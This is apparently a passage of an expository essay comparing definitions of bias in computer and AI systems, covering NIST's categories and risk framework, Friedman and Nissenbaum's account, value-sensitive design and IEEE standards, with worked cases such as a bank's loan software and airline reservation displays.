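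Test and evaluation continues through all the other stages and has its own sources of bias. Testers may lack reliable correct answers to check results against, work in unrealistically good conditions, or look for the result they expect. Schwartz and colleagues cite a review of hundreds of algorithms for identifying COVID that found few were effective. They recommend evaluating performance separately for each population segment, which would have exposed the weakness of model A. If results fall short of the goals, the team should return to pre-design and reconsider its data and statement of the problem.

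### Are the categories too broad to test?

One objection to NIST's scheme is that almost any fault fits more than one category. The bank's skewed loan files are an example. Branch staff favoured salaried applicants because their forms were easier to process, which may be a human bias. If the bank paid staff by the number of forms they completed, the cause was also systemic. The resulting sample was unrepresentative, which is a statistical bias. The same error of six percentage points belongs under all three headings, so two auditors could classify it differently and both be right.

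Schwartz and colleagues have the same difficulty with their own examples. They define deployment bias as the use of a model in ways its developers did not intend, and emergent bias as its use in unanticipated contexts. These definitions are nearly the same, but their chart lists deployment bias under human bias and emergent bias under statistical bias. They illustrate systemic bias with software that identifies gender from faces and often mistakes young boys for girls. They explain this mostly by variation in how much male and female faces differ across ages and ethnic groups, and by unrepresentative training data, both of which an engineer might reasonably call statistical.

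NIST's categories can overlap and still be useful as a list of places to look for bias. Each category suggests a different fix for the loan files. The bank could reweight the sample, stop paying staff for speed, or have someone other than the clerk choose which application to process next. An analyst who considered only the sample would miss the last two.

An auditor can also test narrower claims within a category. To measure automation bias, the bank could give one group of officers 40 loan files with deliberately wrong scores, and give a similar group the same files without scores. If officers misjudge 16 of the files with the scores and 4 without them, the misleading scores have raised the error rate from 10% to 40%. To test a systemic cause, the bank could stop rewarding speed in a random half of its branches and see whether they begin to process more self-employed applicants.

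But these experiments test particular suspicions and cannot show that a bank is free of systemic bias, because there is no complete list of its rules and their effects on every social group. Schwartz and colleagues say that zero risk of bias is impossible, and in 2022 NIST described the socio-technical approach as an emerging area in which measurement techniques still had to be identified. The objection therefore holds against using the three categories as a pass/fail test, but it is weaker against using them to guide an investigation.

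### What "harmful" and "managed" concede

NIST carried the three categories into its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function covers an organisation's risk management as a whole, while organisations can apply the other three to particular systems and stages.

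NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on what organisations should aim for, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Six concern reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability and privacy, and the seventh is "fair – with harmful bias managed". The categories of bias remain the same apart from small changes of name, such as "human-cognitive" for "human". NIST adds that each kind of bias can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

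The wording had changed since 2022, when Schwartz and colleagues' list of characteristics did not include fairness and required only that harmful biases be "mitigated or controlled".

NIST's use of the word "harmful" implies that some bias is acceptable. Schwartz and colleagues describe shopping recommendations that deliberately model customers' implicit biases to show them things they will like. An organisation therefore has to decide which of its system's biases are harmful, much as ISO/IEC's readers have to decide which are unwanted. ISO/IEC tell them to look at the system's objectives, whereas NIST focuses on the effects on individuals, groups and society. NIST's approach makes it harder for the bank to excuse excluding a district by pointing to its own goals. Some cases remain open to dispute, such as an accurate forecast that many people in the district will default because the bank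 used to overcharge them.

NIST calls for harmful bias to be "managed", which implies that some will remain. How much is tolerable depends on what else the organisation wants from the system, because the seven characteristics can conflict. For example, NIST warns that privacy techniques can make a model less accurate when data are sparse, and that this can affect decisions about fairness. If the bank blurs its records to protect its few customers in a small town, it may be unable to tell whether it treats them worse than others. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and asks organisations to resolve trade-offs openly and justify their decisions.

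NIST also distinguishes "fair" from "harmful bias managed". It notes that a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups but remain inaccessible to people with disabilities or poor access to technology. For example, the bank might approve 60% of applicants from each district but accept applications only through a phone app that blind customers cannot use. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem, because the excluded customers never become applicants. NIST does not define fairness, explaining that perceptions of it differ between cultures and between uses of AI.

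### Who decides what is harmful?

NIST leaves these judgements to the organisation, so much depends on who makes them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) raised this in its comments on the framework's second draft. NIST had described users and affected people as playing an important "consultative role", but the ACLU wanted affected communities to be key decision-makers throughout the life of a system. It also wanted people to be able to opt out of algorithmic evaluation without penalty, correct false information and contest decisions. An explanation alone would not be enough, because an applicant who learns that the bank refused a loan over a wrong income figure gains little if nobody will correct it.

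The ACLU also questioned collecting more data as a remedy for statistical bias. Developers who find too few members of a group in their records may gather more data about that group. The ACLU warned that this can exploit the people it is meant to help, particularly in communities that other institutions already monitor closely.

Another complaint was that the draft gave too little guidance on whether to build a system at all and might favour technical solutions too heavily. Schwartz and colleagues had made a similar criticism of other organisations six months earlier. The final text partly addresses the complaint. NIST makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool", and wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to commission or deploy it. But those parties would not make the decision themselves, so the ACLU's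 main demand remained unmet.

NIST could answer that it has no power to meet that demand, since it publishes voluntary guidance and cannot give a district's residents a vote on the bank's lending policy. Residents may also disagree. Some may want easier credit while others, who have seen neighbours fall into debt, want stricter limits, and someone would have to choose who speaks for the district. These are good reasons for caution about how communities should share in decisions, but weaker reasons for letting the bank define harm, because it profits from the system and does not suffer its mistakes as a refused applicant does. NIST could at least have recommended an independent appeal, which requires no agreement within the community.

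### The revision of the framework

The framework's language on bias became a political issue in July 2025, when the Trump White House, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directed NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan lists this instruction under the aim of protecting free speech and American values. The White House also wanted the AI that the government buys to reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

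The instruction does not match the framework exactly. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework does contain some of the instruction's other terms. NIST describes fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity", and recommends a diversity of input from interested parties.

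The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected to the instruction under the heading "Failing to Address Bias in AI Systems" and called AI bias proven. A defender of the plan could reply that the White House had not told NIST to remove references to bias. NIST could remove "equity" and keep all three categories, and a bank would still have to check for unrepresentative data and for officers who trust the software too much.

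Systemic bias is the category most likely to be removed under a broader reading of the instruction. Its definition depends on the idea that ordinary rules can disadvantage a social group without anyone intending it, and diversity and equity programmes are largely based on the same idea. An editor would have reason to remove the category if they considered that idea a political agenda, but not if they were only searching for particular words.

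By 2026, NIST had announced on its website that a revised version was in progress. Its other work that year gives little indication of how the revision would treat bias. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a NIST guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, based on the framework's existing characteristics. It lists eight examples of trustworthy systems, including plant monitors that resist tampering and robots with redundant safety systems, but none concerns bias. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, since a guide for critical infrastructure would probably focus on safety and security anyway.

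On 9 December 2026, NIST announced the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and invited public comment. The new name follows a change in government vocabulary. In *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in October that the department was extending President Trump's preferred term to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

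## Bias as unfair discrimination: value-sensitive design

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) uses "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. Bias in this sense is always harmful, whereas NIST asks organisations to manage harmful bias, which allows for bias that does no harm. Friedman and Nissenbaum acknowledge that the word can also mean any slant. In that looser sense, a shopper who avoids bruised fruit is biased, and so is an employer who refuses to hire members of minorities, but only the employer does something morally wrong. ISO/IEC's definition covers both people, while Friedman and Nissenbaum reserve the term for cases like the employer's.

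Under their definition, discrimination must be both systematic and unfair to count as bias. A random glitch that lowers one applicant's credit rating is not bias because it could have affected anyone. A clock error that made Patriot missiles steadily less accurate was systematic, but it is not bias either because it was not unfair discrimination, even if its effects were deadly.

A system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on grounds that are "unreasonable or inappropriate". The bank denies people a good when it refuses them a loan, and assigns them a bad outcome when it charges them a higher interest rate, but neither is unfair in itself. It is reasonable for the bank to refuse people who seldom pay their bills, but not to refuse people because of their surnames.

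Friedman and Nissenbaum do not explain how "unreasonable" differs from "inappropriate". One plausible reading is that a ground is unreasonable if it is irrelevant to the decision, and inappropriate if it is relevant but the decision-maker still should not use it. Living in the district where overcharging by loan officers lowered the repayment rate to 72% would then be a reasonable ground for refusing a loan, but perhaps an inappropriate one. If it is inappropriate, the refusals are unfair under this definition.

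### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum built their categories from 17 computer systems in fields such as banking, commerce, education, medicine and law. They knew most of these systems from published accounts. They looked for instances of bias, described the source of each, and generalised the descriptions into categories, which they then tested on further instances and refined. This procedure can show that a source of bias exists, but not how common it is, because the 17 systems were not a random sample.

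The result is three main categories, which differ in where the bias originates:

| Category | Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Individual | A client's racial prejudices enter the specifications for loan software |
| | Societal | Educational software appeals more to boys, reflecting gender bias in the wider culture |
| Technical | Computer tools | An organ-donor database favours the patients who appear on its first screens |
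| | Decontextualised algorithms | Planes that are ready at the same time take off in alphabetical order of airline |
| | Random number generation | A faulty generator for allocating a scarce drug favours people near the end of the list |
| | Formalisation of human constructs | A program advises defendants on plea bargains as if the law were never ambiguous |
| Emergent | New societal knowledge | A medical program for AIDS patients cannot take in new discoveries |
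| | Mismatch in expertise | A cash machine with long written instructions stands in an area where few people can read |
| | Mismatch in values | A mathematics game rewards competition, but its pupils come from a culture that prefers cooperation |

Preexisting bias comes from people, institutions or attitudes that are independent of the system and usually predate it. It often enters the system unintentionally. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from the way designers turn a problem into something a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically some time after the design is finished, when knowledge, users or values no longer match the designers' assumptions.

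One system can have all three kinds of bias. In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London translated the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program that could work out who was a citizen. Under the act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, while a woman was the mother of all of hers. The program reproduced this rule, a preexisting bias. It also treated legal language as if it had one exact meaning, a source of technical bias. If people without legal training used it to advise immigrants, they might not know when to question its answers, and applicants with no lawyer would suffer from an emergent bias.

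Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, report concerns that research on fair machine learning concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias. A bank with the same focus might remove all past prejudice from its loan files and still use its lending software in a branch whose customers it was not designed for.

### Airline reservation systems

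In the 1980s, US travel agents booked flights through computer systems that searched a database and ranked the results. American Airlines' Sabre and United Airlines' Apollo dominated the market. Rival airlines complained to the US Justice Department about anticompetitive practices, alleging, among other things, that the two systems were biased.

The algorithms ranked journeys on a single airline above those that combined airlines. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a traveller who flies from Phoenix to New York with American and changes planes there for London. All else being equal, the system would rank American's flight to London above the British carrier's, although the traveller has to change planes and clear customs either way. The rule disadvantaged foreign airlines with few or no flights inside the United States, and domestic airlines that did not fly abroad.

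The display increased the damage. Each screen showed only two to five options, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Suppose eight equally good flights fill two screens of four, and agents divide their bookings evenly among the flights on each screen. Each flight on the first screen then gets 22.5% of the bookings, and each one on the second gets 2.5%. An airline that slips from fourth place to fifth loses eight-ninths of its bookings, even if the algorithm scores its flight only slightly lower.

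The discrimination was systematic because the same rule applied to every search. Whether it was unfair depends on the reason for the rule. An airline could argue that passengers are better off with one carrier, which has to look after them if they miss a connection. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example excludes this defence by assuming that both journeys are equally inconvenient. If many travellers did benefit from staying with one airline, some preference for such journeys would be reasonable, though perhaps not one strong enough to push rivals off the first screen.

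The category also depends on the history of the rule. If the airlines chose it to divert passengers from their competitors, the bias was preexisting. The small screen is a technical limitation that made the order of the flights matter far more than it would on a long printed list. Friedman and Nissenbaum also imagine a system that began with only domestic airlines, where the preference caused no systematic unfairness, and later added international ones. The same code would then produce an emergent bias.

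### The medical residency match

Most new medical graduates in the United States get their first hospital post through a central matching programme. Students rank hospitals, hospitals rank students, and an algorithm pairs them. Critics charged that the algorithm favoured hospitals whenever the two sides wanted different things. Friedman and Nissenbaum reproduce a small example, with two students and two hospitals that each have one post:

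| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| Student 2 | Hospital B | Hospital A |
| Hospital A | Student 2 | Student 1 |
| Hospital B | Student 1 | Student 2 |

The algorithm first looks for a student and a hospital that rank each other first, and finds none. It then looks for pairs in which the hospital ranks the student first and the student ranks the hospital second. It finds two, so it assigns Student 1 to Hospital B and Student 2 to Hospital A. Both hospitals get their first choice, while both students get their second.

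If the second step instead looks for pairs in which the student ranks the hospital first and the hospital ranks the student second, Student 1 goes to Hospital A and Student 2 to Hospital B. Both students then get their first choice, and both hospitals get their second.

Neither outcome leaves a student and a hospital who would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Economists call such a match stable. Stability is the usual test of a good match, but both outcomes pass it, so the designers had to choose whose wishes came first. If there is no good reason to prefer either side, the original algorithm is biased against students and the reversed one is equally biased against hospitals. One could argue that students should have priority because each has only one career at stake, while a hospital usually fills several posts. Applying the 1996 definition requires an argument of this kind,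 which the definition itself does not provide.

The match also worked badly for couples who both needed posts in the same area. In the 1950s, when few women studied medicine and such couples were rare, its designers had planned for individual applicants. As these couples became more common, a procedure that had caused little trouble put them at a disadvantage, which is emergent bias. The administrators eventually changed the algorithm to place couples more fairly.

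### Remedies

Friedman and Nissenbaum propose different remedies for each category. To counter preexisting bias, designers should examine a system's specifications from their first negotiations with the client, and should know enough about society to recognise prejudice. They should also look for users they might otherwise forget, and include them in field tests. Some remedies are simple, such as marking danger on a map by brightness as well as hue, which makes the map easier for colour-blind people to read.

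To prevent technical bias, designers have to picture an algorithm in use. An alphabetical list is easy to search, but the same names are always at the top. Randomizing the order gives every name an equal chance of a top place but makes each one harder to find. The better choice depends on the list's purpose, so designers have to weigh convenience against equal access.

Emergent bias is harder to prevent because nobody can foresee every use of a system. Friedman and Nissenbaum advise designing for the likely uses and stating the system's limits prominently, perhaps on one of the first screens. If circumstances change, those who run the system should repair it, as the administrators of the residency match did.

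A client may want to keep a bias. For example, airline executives might knowingly support a ranking that sells more of their own tickets. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this bias could count as desired because it serves the system's objectives, but Friedman and Nissenbaum would still call it a bias, regardless of who profits. They recognise that a designer who objects alone is in a weak position and needs the profession's support. They therefore argue that freedom from bias should be one of the criteria for judging a system's quality, as reliability and safety already are.

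### Freedom from bias as a design aim

Value-sensitive design makes this criterion an aim for designers to pursue from the start. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, lists 13 values that computer systems often affect, including privacy, trust, autonomy and freedom from bias. It defines bias as "systematic unfairness perpetrated on individuals or groups", without mentioning anyone who benefits. A hidden fee that the bank charges every borrower would count as bias under this definition but not under the original. The shorter wording is probably an abbreviation, since the paper cites the 1996 article for it.

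Designers who use the method move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned, for example through interviews, surveys or experiments. In a technical investigation, they examine how a technology's features help or hinder a value, or develop new features that support it.

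The UrbanSim project made freedom from bias an explicit aim. Its software predicts how a metropolitan area will develop over twenty years or more, so planners can use it to compare policies, such as building a rail line or a motorway. If its predictions were biased towards one policy, they could influence a public decision while appearing only to describe the future.

In the conceptual investigation, the team separated the values that the program itself should support from those that only some residents held. It chose fairness, accountability and democracy for the program, and interpreted fairness as freedom from bias, meaning that the program must not discriminate unfairly against any group or favour one policy or mode of transport over another. Residents' other values, such as walkable neighbourhoods, property rights and space for businesses to expand, often conflicted. The program was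 supposed to let people judge a plan by any of these values.

For the empirical part, the team used policy studies, local projects and existing research on how people think about the environment. These helped the team sort the program's results into economic, environmental and social indicators, such as the amount of rural land lost each year or the degree of poverty segregation. The team also empirically evaluated a website where residents could choose the indicators that mattered to them.

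In the technical investigation, the team turned the aim into requirements for the software. A simulation of car traffic can divide a city into fairly large areas, but these are too large to show short journeys on foot. A program that could not represent walking would show little benefit from better footpaths, and its forecasts would favour roads even if every calculation were correct. Modelling pedestrians therefore required a finer scale. The team accepted the extra difficulty, partly because the program was not supposed to favour one mode of transport.

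To test the program, the team gave it 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon and compared its predictions for 1994 with what happened. The predicted and actual distributions of jobs had a correlation of 0.917, allowing for errors of one grid cell. This is good evidence that the program could predict where people would work, but weaker evidence that it was free from bias, because a forecast can be accurate for a whole city and still be poor for a few neighbourhoods.

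An investigation can also change the designers' initial concepts. In a project on web browsers, Friedman and colleagues began with five criteria for informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. Their tests suggested that people who face too many requests stop reading and click automatically, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

The method also requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders, who never use a system but are affected by it. At the bank, loan officers use the software, but its mistakes mostly harm applicants. Friedman and colleagues describe a study of office screens that showed a live view of a public plaza. The researchers tested the office workers and surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza, and found that more women than men were concerned about their privacy. They would have missed this difference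 if they had asked only the people watching the screens.

### From a method to a standard: IEEE 7000

IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes standards, brought similar ideas into a formal process with IEEE 7000 in 2021. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the standard works. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the project throughout its five years. Their earlier paper, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), names value-sensitive design among the method's sources.

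Spiekermann and Winkler credit value-sensitive design with more than 200 case studies, but criticise it for having no strict process that companies can follow consistently. IEEE 7000 provides such a process. A project team and representatives of the people affected begin by asking three questions, each drawn from a moral theory: what good and harm the system would do if many people used it (utilitarianism), how it would affect people's character in the long run (virtue ethics), and which of their own principles they consider important enough to preserve in society (duty ethics).

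The team groups the answers around core values, uses the law and the philosophical literature to fill gaps, and has executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups. It then turns each value into requirements. Suppose the bank's core value is fairness, and fruit pickers say this means counting their seasonal income properly. The requirement might be that officers can record seasonal work for every applicant. The team asks what could prevent this and finds that the database has no code for such work. The remedy, which the standard calls a control, is to add one. A document called the Value Register links the control to the original value, so an auditor can later trace why the code exists.

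Spiekermann and Winkler prefer not to begin with a ready-made list of values. They describe students who assessed a system for tracking elderly customers in a fashion shop. Those who had first read a list of values that included privacy named it the most important issue, while those who had instead visited the shop and talked to customers chose helpfulness. The list may explain this difference, but so may the second group's contact with customers. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* also describes the trade-off in using a fixed list, which contains values widely thought important but may overlook those that matter in a particular setting.

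The process produces long lists of concerns. For a telemedicine company in Vienna, students identified 54 possible violations of values and 63 values the system could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development does. These results come from case studies by people who helped develop the method, and finding more possible harms does not guarantee a less harmful system.

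### IEEE 7003 and algorithmic bias

IEEE has also produced a standard on bias. *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, an entry in AI Standards Hub's database of AI standards, records the project's original aim of helping developers to "address and eliminate issues of negative bias". Negative bias included using information known to conflict with laws on characteristics such as race and sex. It also included bias against other groups if it reduced their well-being and there were good reasons to consider it inappropriate. Like Friedman and Nissenbaum, the project's founders were concerned with bias that someone could show to be wrong.

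The standard took seven years to develop, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, and was published in January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024. In its announcement, IEEE's working group distinguishes "productive bias", which guides automated decisions and which developers should optimise, from "harmful bias", which contributes to systemic inequality and which they should reduce. "Bias" alone therefore no longer implies that anything is wrong, which is closer to ISO/IEC's usage than to Friedman and Nissenbaum's.

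The stated purpose of IEEE (2024) is for developers to define, measure and communicate how they use bias, and to avoid "unwanted differential impact on stakeholders". The bank could satisfy the first part by recording that its software deliberately favours applicants with low debts. The second part again raises the question of who must consider the impact unwanted.

The contents of IEEE (2025) include guidelines for setting and communicating the limits within which developers have tested an algorithm, much as Friedman and Nissenbaum recommended in 1996 to guard against emergent bias. They also include ways to stop users from misreading results, for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

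### The missing standard of fairness

The 1996 definition counts a systematic difference as bias if it is unfair. To apply it, people must already have a view about which grounds for treating people differently are appropriate. Friedman and Nissenbaum recognised this when they wrote that whether software for affirmative action is biased depends on whether affirmative action is fair, a question they left outside their article.

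Value-sensitive design consults the people affected, but this may not solve the problem, because they may disagree or be wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 customers surveyed by the bank would rather it did not lend in the shunned district. The bank would learn what they want, but not whether it would be right to do it. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, quote Noëmi Manders-Huits's complaint that the method cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* repeats the criticism and calls it the method's main limitation.

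A related worry is about the designers, who choose whom to consult and how to interpret the answers. Alan Borning, who helped develop value-sensitive design, and Michael Muller pointed out that its practitioners often write in a disembodied voice. This hides their values and gives their conclusions more authority than they deserve. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* adds that the method offers no moral justification for choosing between conflicting values.

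Jacobs and Huldtgren also object to the claim that some values are universal, because evidence that everyone holds a value cannot show that they ought to. The objection is only partly fair to Friedman and colleagues, who present universality as an empirical claim about certain values and state that "is" does not imply "ought". But they still need some other reason why people ought to hold those values.

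Defenders reply that the gap is deliberate. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) define values broadly, as the things that matter to people, with particular attention to moral ones. They note that some moral philosophers find this too vague, while other researchers find it too universal. They leave each project to fill in the details, whether from Buddhism, an ethics of care or a theory that judges actions by their consequences, but designers must still consider everyone affected.

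This is a good reason not to build one moral theory into a method meant for people with different convictions. It is a less satisfactory answer to the question of whose view counts, because in practice it leaves the decision to the designers or the client who pays them. The duty to consider the district's residents ensures that the bank hears them, but does not determine how much weight their views should have.

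Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021), in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, defend the same openness by comparing the method to a compass. They call it "formative" because it guides designers without dictating their steps, unlike the IEEE 7000 project, which they describe as prescriptive. They argue that too many instructions could lead designers to ignore the realities of a situation and do more harm than good. The argument is convincing about procedure, since UrbanSim and a loan program clearly need different kinds of research. The compass comparison is less convincing, because two compasses in the same place should point the same way, while two teams using value-sensitive design could reach opposite conclusions about the same loan.

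Jacobs and Huldtgren would have designers name an ethical theory at the start. They recommend "mid-level" principles, such as respect for autonomy, which are more specific than a complete moral theory and which followers of different theories may accept. Designers could still choose their principles but would have to justify them, and other people could then challenge the choice.

In the bank's district, this would help only so far, because the principles could conflict. One principle might be that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing, which would count against refusing people loans because of defaults that the bank's overcharging had caused. Another might be that a lender should not give people loans they are unlikely to repay, which would count in favour of some of the same refusals. Jacobs and Huldtgren accept that people can rank such principles differently, and that it is unclear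 how to justify a decision when the principles conflict.

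## The same cases under the three definitions

The same system can count as biased under one of the three definitions but not another, even when everyone agrees on what it does. ISO/IEC discuss three test cases: a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, a hiring system weighted towards an under-represented gender, and a policy that rejects every applicant. Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss four more in their 1996 article: the clock error in Patriot missiles, a one-off glitch that lowers the credit rating of an applicant with an ethnic surname, a credit-advice program that regularly marks down applicants with ethnic surnames, and one that marks down applicants with poor payment records.

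The table applies each definition to all seven. NIST has no single definition, so its column gives the category that would apply, if any.

| Case | ISO/IEC | Friedman and Nissenbaum | NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car takes mailboxes for fire hydrants | Biased: it consistently misclassifies one kind of object | Not biased: it treats nobody unfairly | Statistical and computational: a systematic error |
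| Hiring system favours an under-represented gender | Biased, with a positive effect: it treats the genders differently | Biased only if the preference is unfair | Systemic, read literally: an employer's practice favours one social group |
| Policy rejects every applicant | Not biased: it makes no distinction between applicants | Not biased: it favours nobody | Statistical and computational, if a rejection means "unqualified" |
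| Patriot clock error | Biased: it tracks later targets worse than earlier ones | Not biased: systematic, but not unfair discrimination | Statistical and computational: a systematic error |
| One-off glitch hits an applicant with an ethnic surname | Not biased: not systematic | Not biased: it could have hit anyone | None: a random error |
| Program marks down ethnic surnames | Biased: it treats some names worse than others | Biased: systematic, and on unreasonable grounds | Any of the three, depending on the source |
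| Program marks down poor payment records | Biased, but desired: the lender's objective requires it | Not biased: the ground is reasonable | None, if the records are accurate and the rule does not disadvantage a social group |

Under all three approaches, the glitch is not bias and marking down ethnic surnames is. They differ on the other five cases. ISO/IEC's definition and NIST's categories can each cover five of the seven cases, but not the same five. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition certainly covers one case, and it covers a second if favouring the under-represented gender is unfair.

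NIST would presumably say that the hiring system has a bias that does no harm. This may look odd, but NIST describes systemic bias as including practices that favour some social groups, and doesn't mention whether the advantage makes up for an earlier disadvantage.

### Four tests

A case counts as bias or not depending on whether the behaviour is systematic, whether it differs between groups, whether it departs from some truth, and whether it is unfair.

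| Case | Systematic? | Difference between groups? | Error? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted hiring | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Disputed |
| Rejecting everyone | Yes | Not among applicants | If it means "unqualified" | To qualified applicants |
| Patriot clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glitch | No | No | Yes | Not as discrimination |
| Ethnic surnames | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
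| Payment records | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The ISO/IEC definition requires only a systematic difference between groups. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition also requires the difference to be unfair. NIST's statistical category includes any systematic error, even one that affects everyone equally.

A single result rarely shows whether a fault is systematic. Suppose the bank's software lowers the rating of an applicant called Muñoz. A tester could submit the same finances 20 times under that name and 20 times under the name Smith. If the rating never drops again, the first drop was probably random. If it drops every time for Muñoz, the software may be unable to read the letter "ñ", and the fault would then affect everyone with that letter in their name. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have grounds to call this bias, even though nobody intended it.

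Whether a policy is biased under ISO/IEC's definition depends on which groups are compared. ISO/IEC call a policy of rejecting every applicant unbiased because it does not differentiate between categories of applicant, though they add that qualified people would see it as unfair. But suppose the employer's current staff are 95 men and 5 women. They keep their jobs, so the policy treats them better than the applicants and keeps the workforce almost entirely male. Staff and applicants are both groups in ISO/IEC's broad sense, so an auditor who compared the two would find a bias.

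Treating everyone equally can also mean treating everyone badly. A reviewer of the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) recalls a player's remark that the American football coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone the same, "just like dogs". *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) distinguishes comparative harms, in which an algorithm unjustly favours one group over another, from non-comparative harms, in which it makes everyone worse off. Someone who checks only for differences between groups could miss a harm that affects everyone.

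An algorithm can treat two groups the same and still be wrong more often about one of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. An algorithm that rejects everyone as unqualified is wrong about 50% of the men and 20% of the women. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) considers a purely descriptive definition on which an algorithm is biased if its predictions are more accurate for some classes than for others. This algorithm is biased by that definition but not by ISO/IEC's, because it treats everyone the same. Neither definition mentions morality.

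A system can also be unfair without making an error. Suppose people with certain surnames did default more often in the bank's records. A program that marks down those names may predict defaults better than one that ignores them, but Friedman and Nissenbaum would still call it biased. Psychologists who study recruitment have a similar dispute. One critic of their experiments objects that acting on a stereotype may be a sound use of statistical evidence, and so not an error from a Bayesian perspective. Seppälä (2022), in *How should we understand "bias" as a thick concept*, replies that researchers can still call such decisions biased, and even erroneous, because they reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination.

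Fairness can remain in doubt even when everyone knows the facts. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, imagine a trait that is relevant to job performance and unobjectionable to use, but hard to measure. It correlates with gender, which is easier to record. They leave open whether an employer may use gender as a stand-in for the trait. Using gender would be bias under ISO/IEC's definition either way, because it would be a systematic difference in treatment, but under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition it would be bias only if it were unfair.

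### The argument for a neutral word

The practical argument for using "bias" as ISO/IEC do has four steps:

1. Engineers can detect that a system treats groups differently without first deciding whether it should.
2. Some of these differences are harmless, and some correct an injustice.
3. Engineers therefore need a word for such differences that does not imply wrongdoing.
4. "Bias" should be that word.

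Engineers can often detect a difference before anyone knows whether it will do harm. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for their classes to start. An engineer could have predicted that alphabetical order would separate ethnic groups. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identified as white.

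Stinson also supervised a university exam in a hall where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The hall was as good as the others, so no student was disadvantaged. The exam arrangement and the school boards' arrangement are both biased in ISO/IEC's sense, but only the school boards' is biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's. Someone using ISO/IEC's neutral definition would have noticed the problem with the classes earlier, but would also have flagged the exam, where there was no problem.

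Some differences are also worth introducing on purpose. Danks and London point out that an algorithm for allocating health care could preserve an unjust status quo if it learned from current records. Its developers might therefore train it on data that reflect the distribution they want, introducing a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. The people who maintain the algorithm need to know about this departure from the records, but it would be misleading to describe it with a word that implies wrongdoing.

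None of this shows that the neutral word has to be "bias". ISO/IEC could have written "difference in treatment" instead. The best remaining reason for choosing "bias" is that people already use it neutrally. Antony (2022), a philosopher, argues that the word fundamentally means a tendency, and that a coin more likely to land on one face is biased even though nothing is wrong with it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that some non-evaluative uses of the word are correct.

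Kelly seems right about this, since few people would correct a statistician who called an estimate biased. But a correct use of the word can still mislead, because readers of a report on hiring are more likely to think of discrimination than of biased coins.

### What a neutral word can hide

Critics of the neutral usage point out that an organisation has to decide which differences to correct. Where jobs or loans are at stake, this is a moral decision. If "bias" is neutral, another word has to express that judgement. ISO/IEC use "unwanted" and NIST uses "harmful", but readers may mistake these for technical terms and miss the moral judgement.

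The danger seems greater with "unwanted", which refers to the system's objectives, than with "harmful", which at least prompts readers to ask whom the system harms. When the car confuses mailboxes with hydrants, the error serves no objective, so it is unwanted on a literal reading, even though ISO/IEC call its effect neutral.

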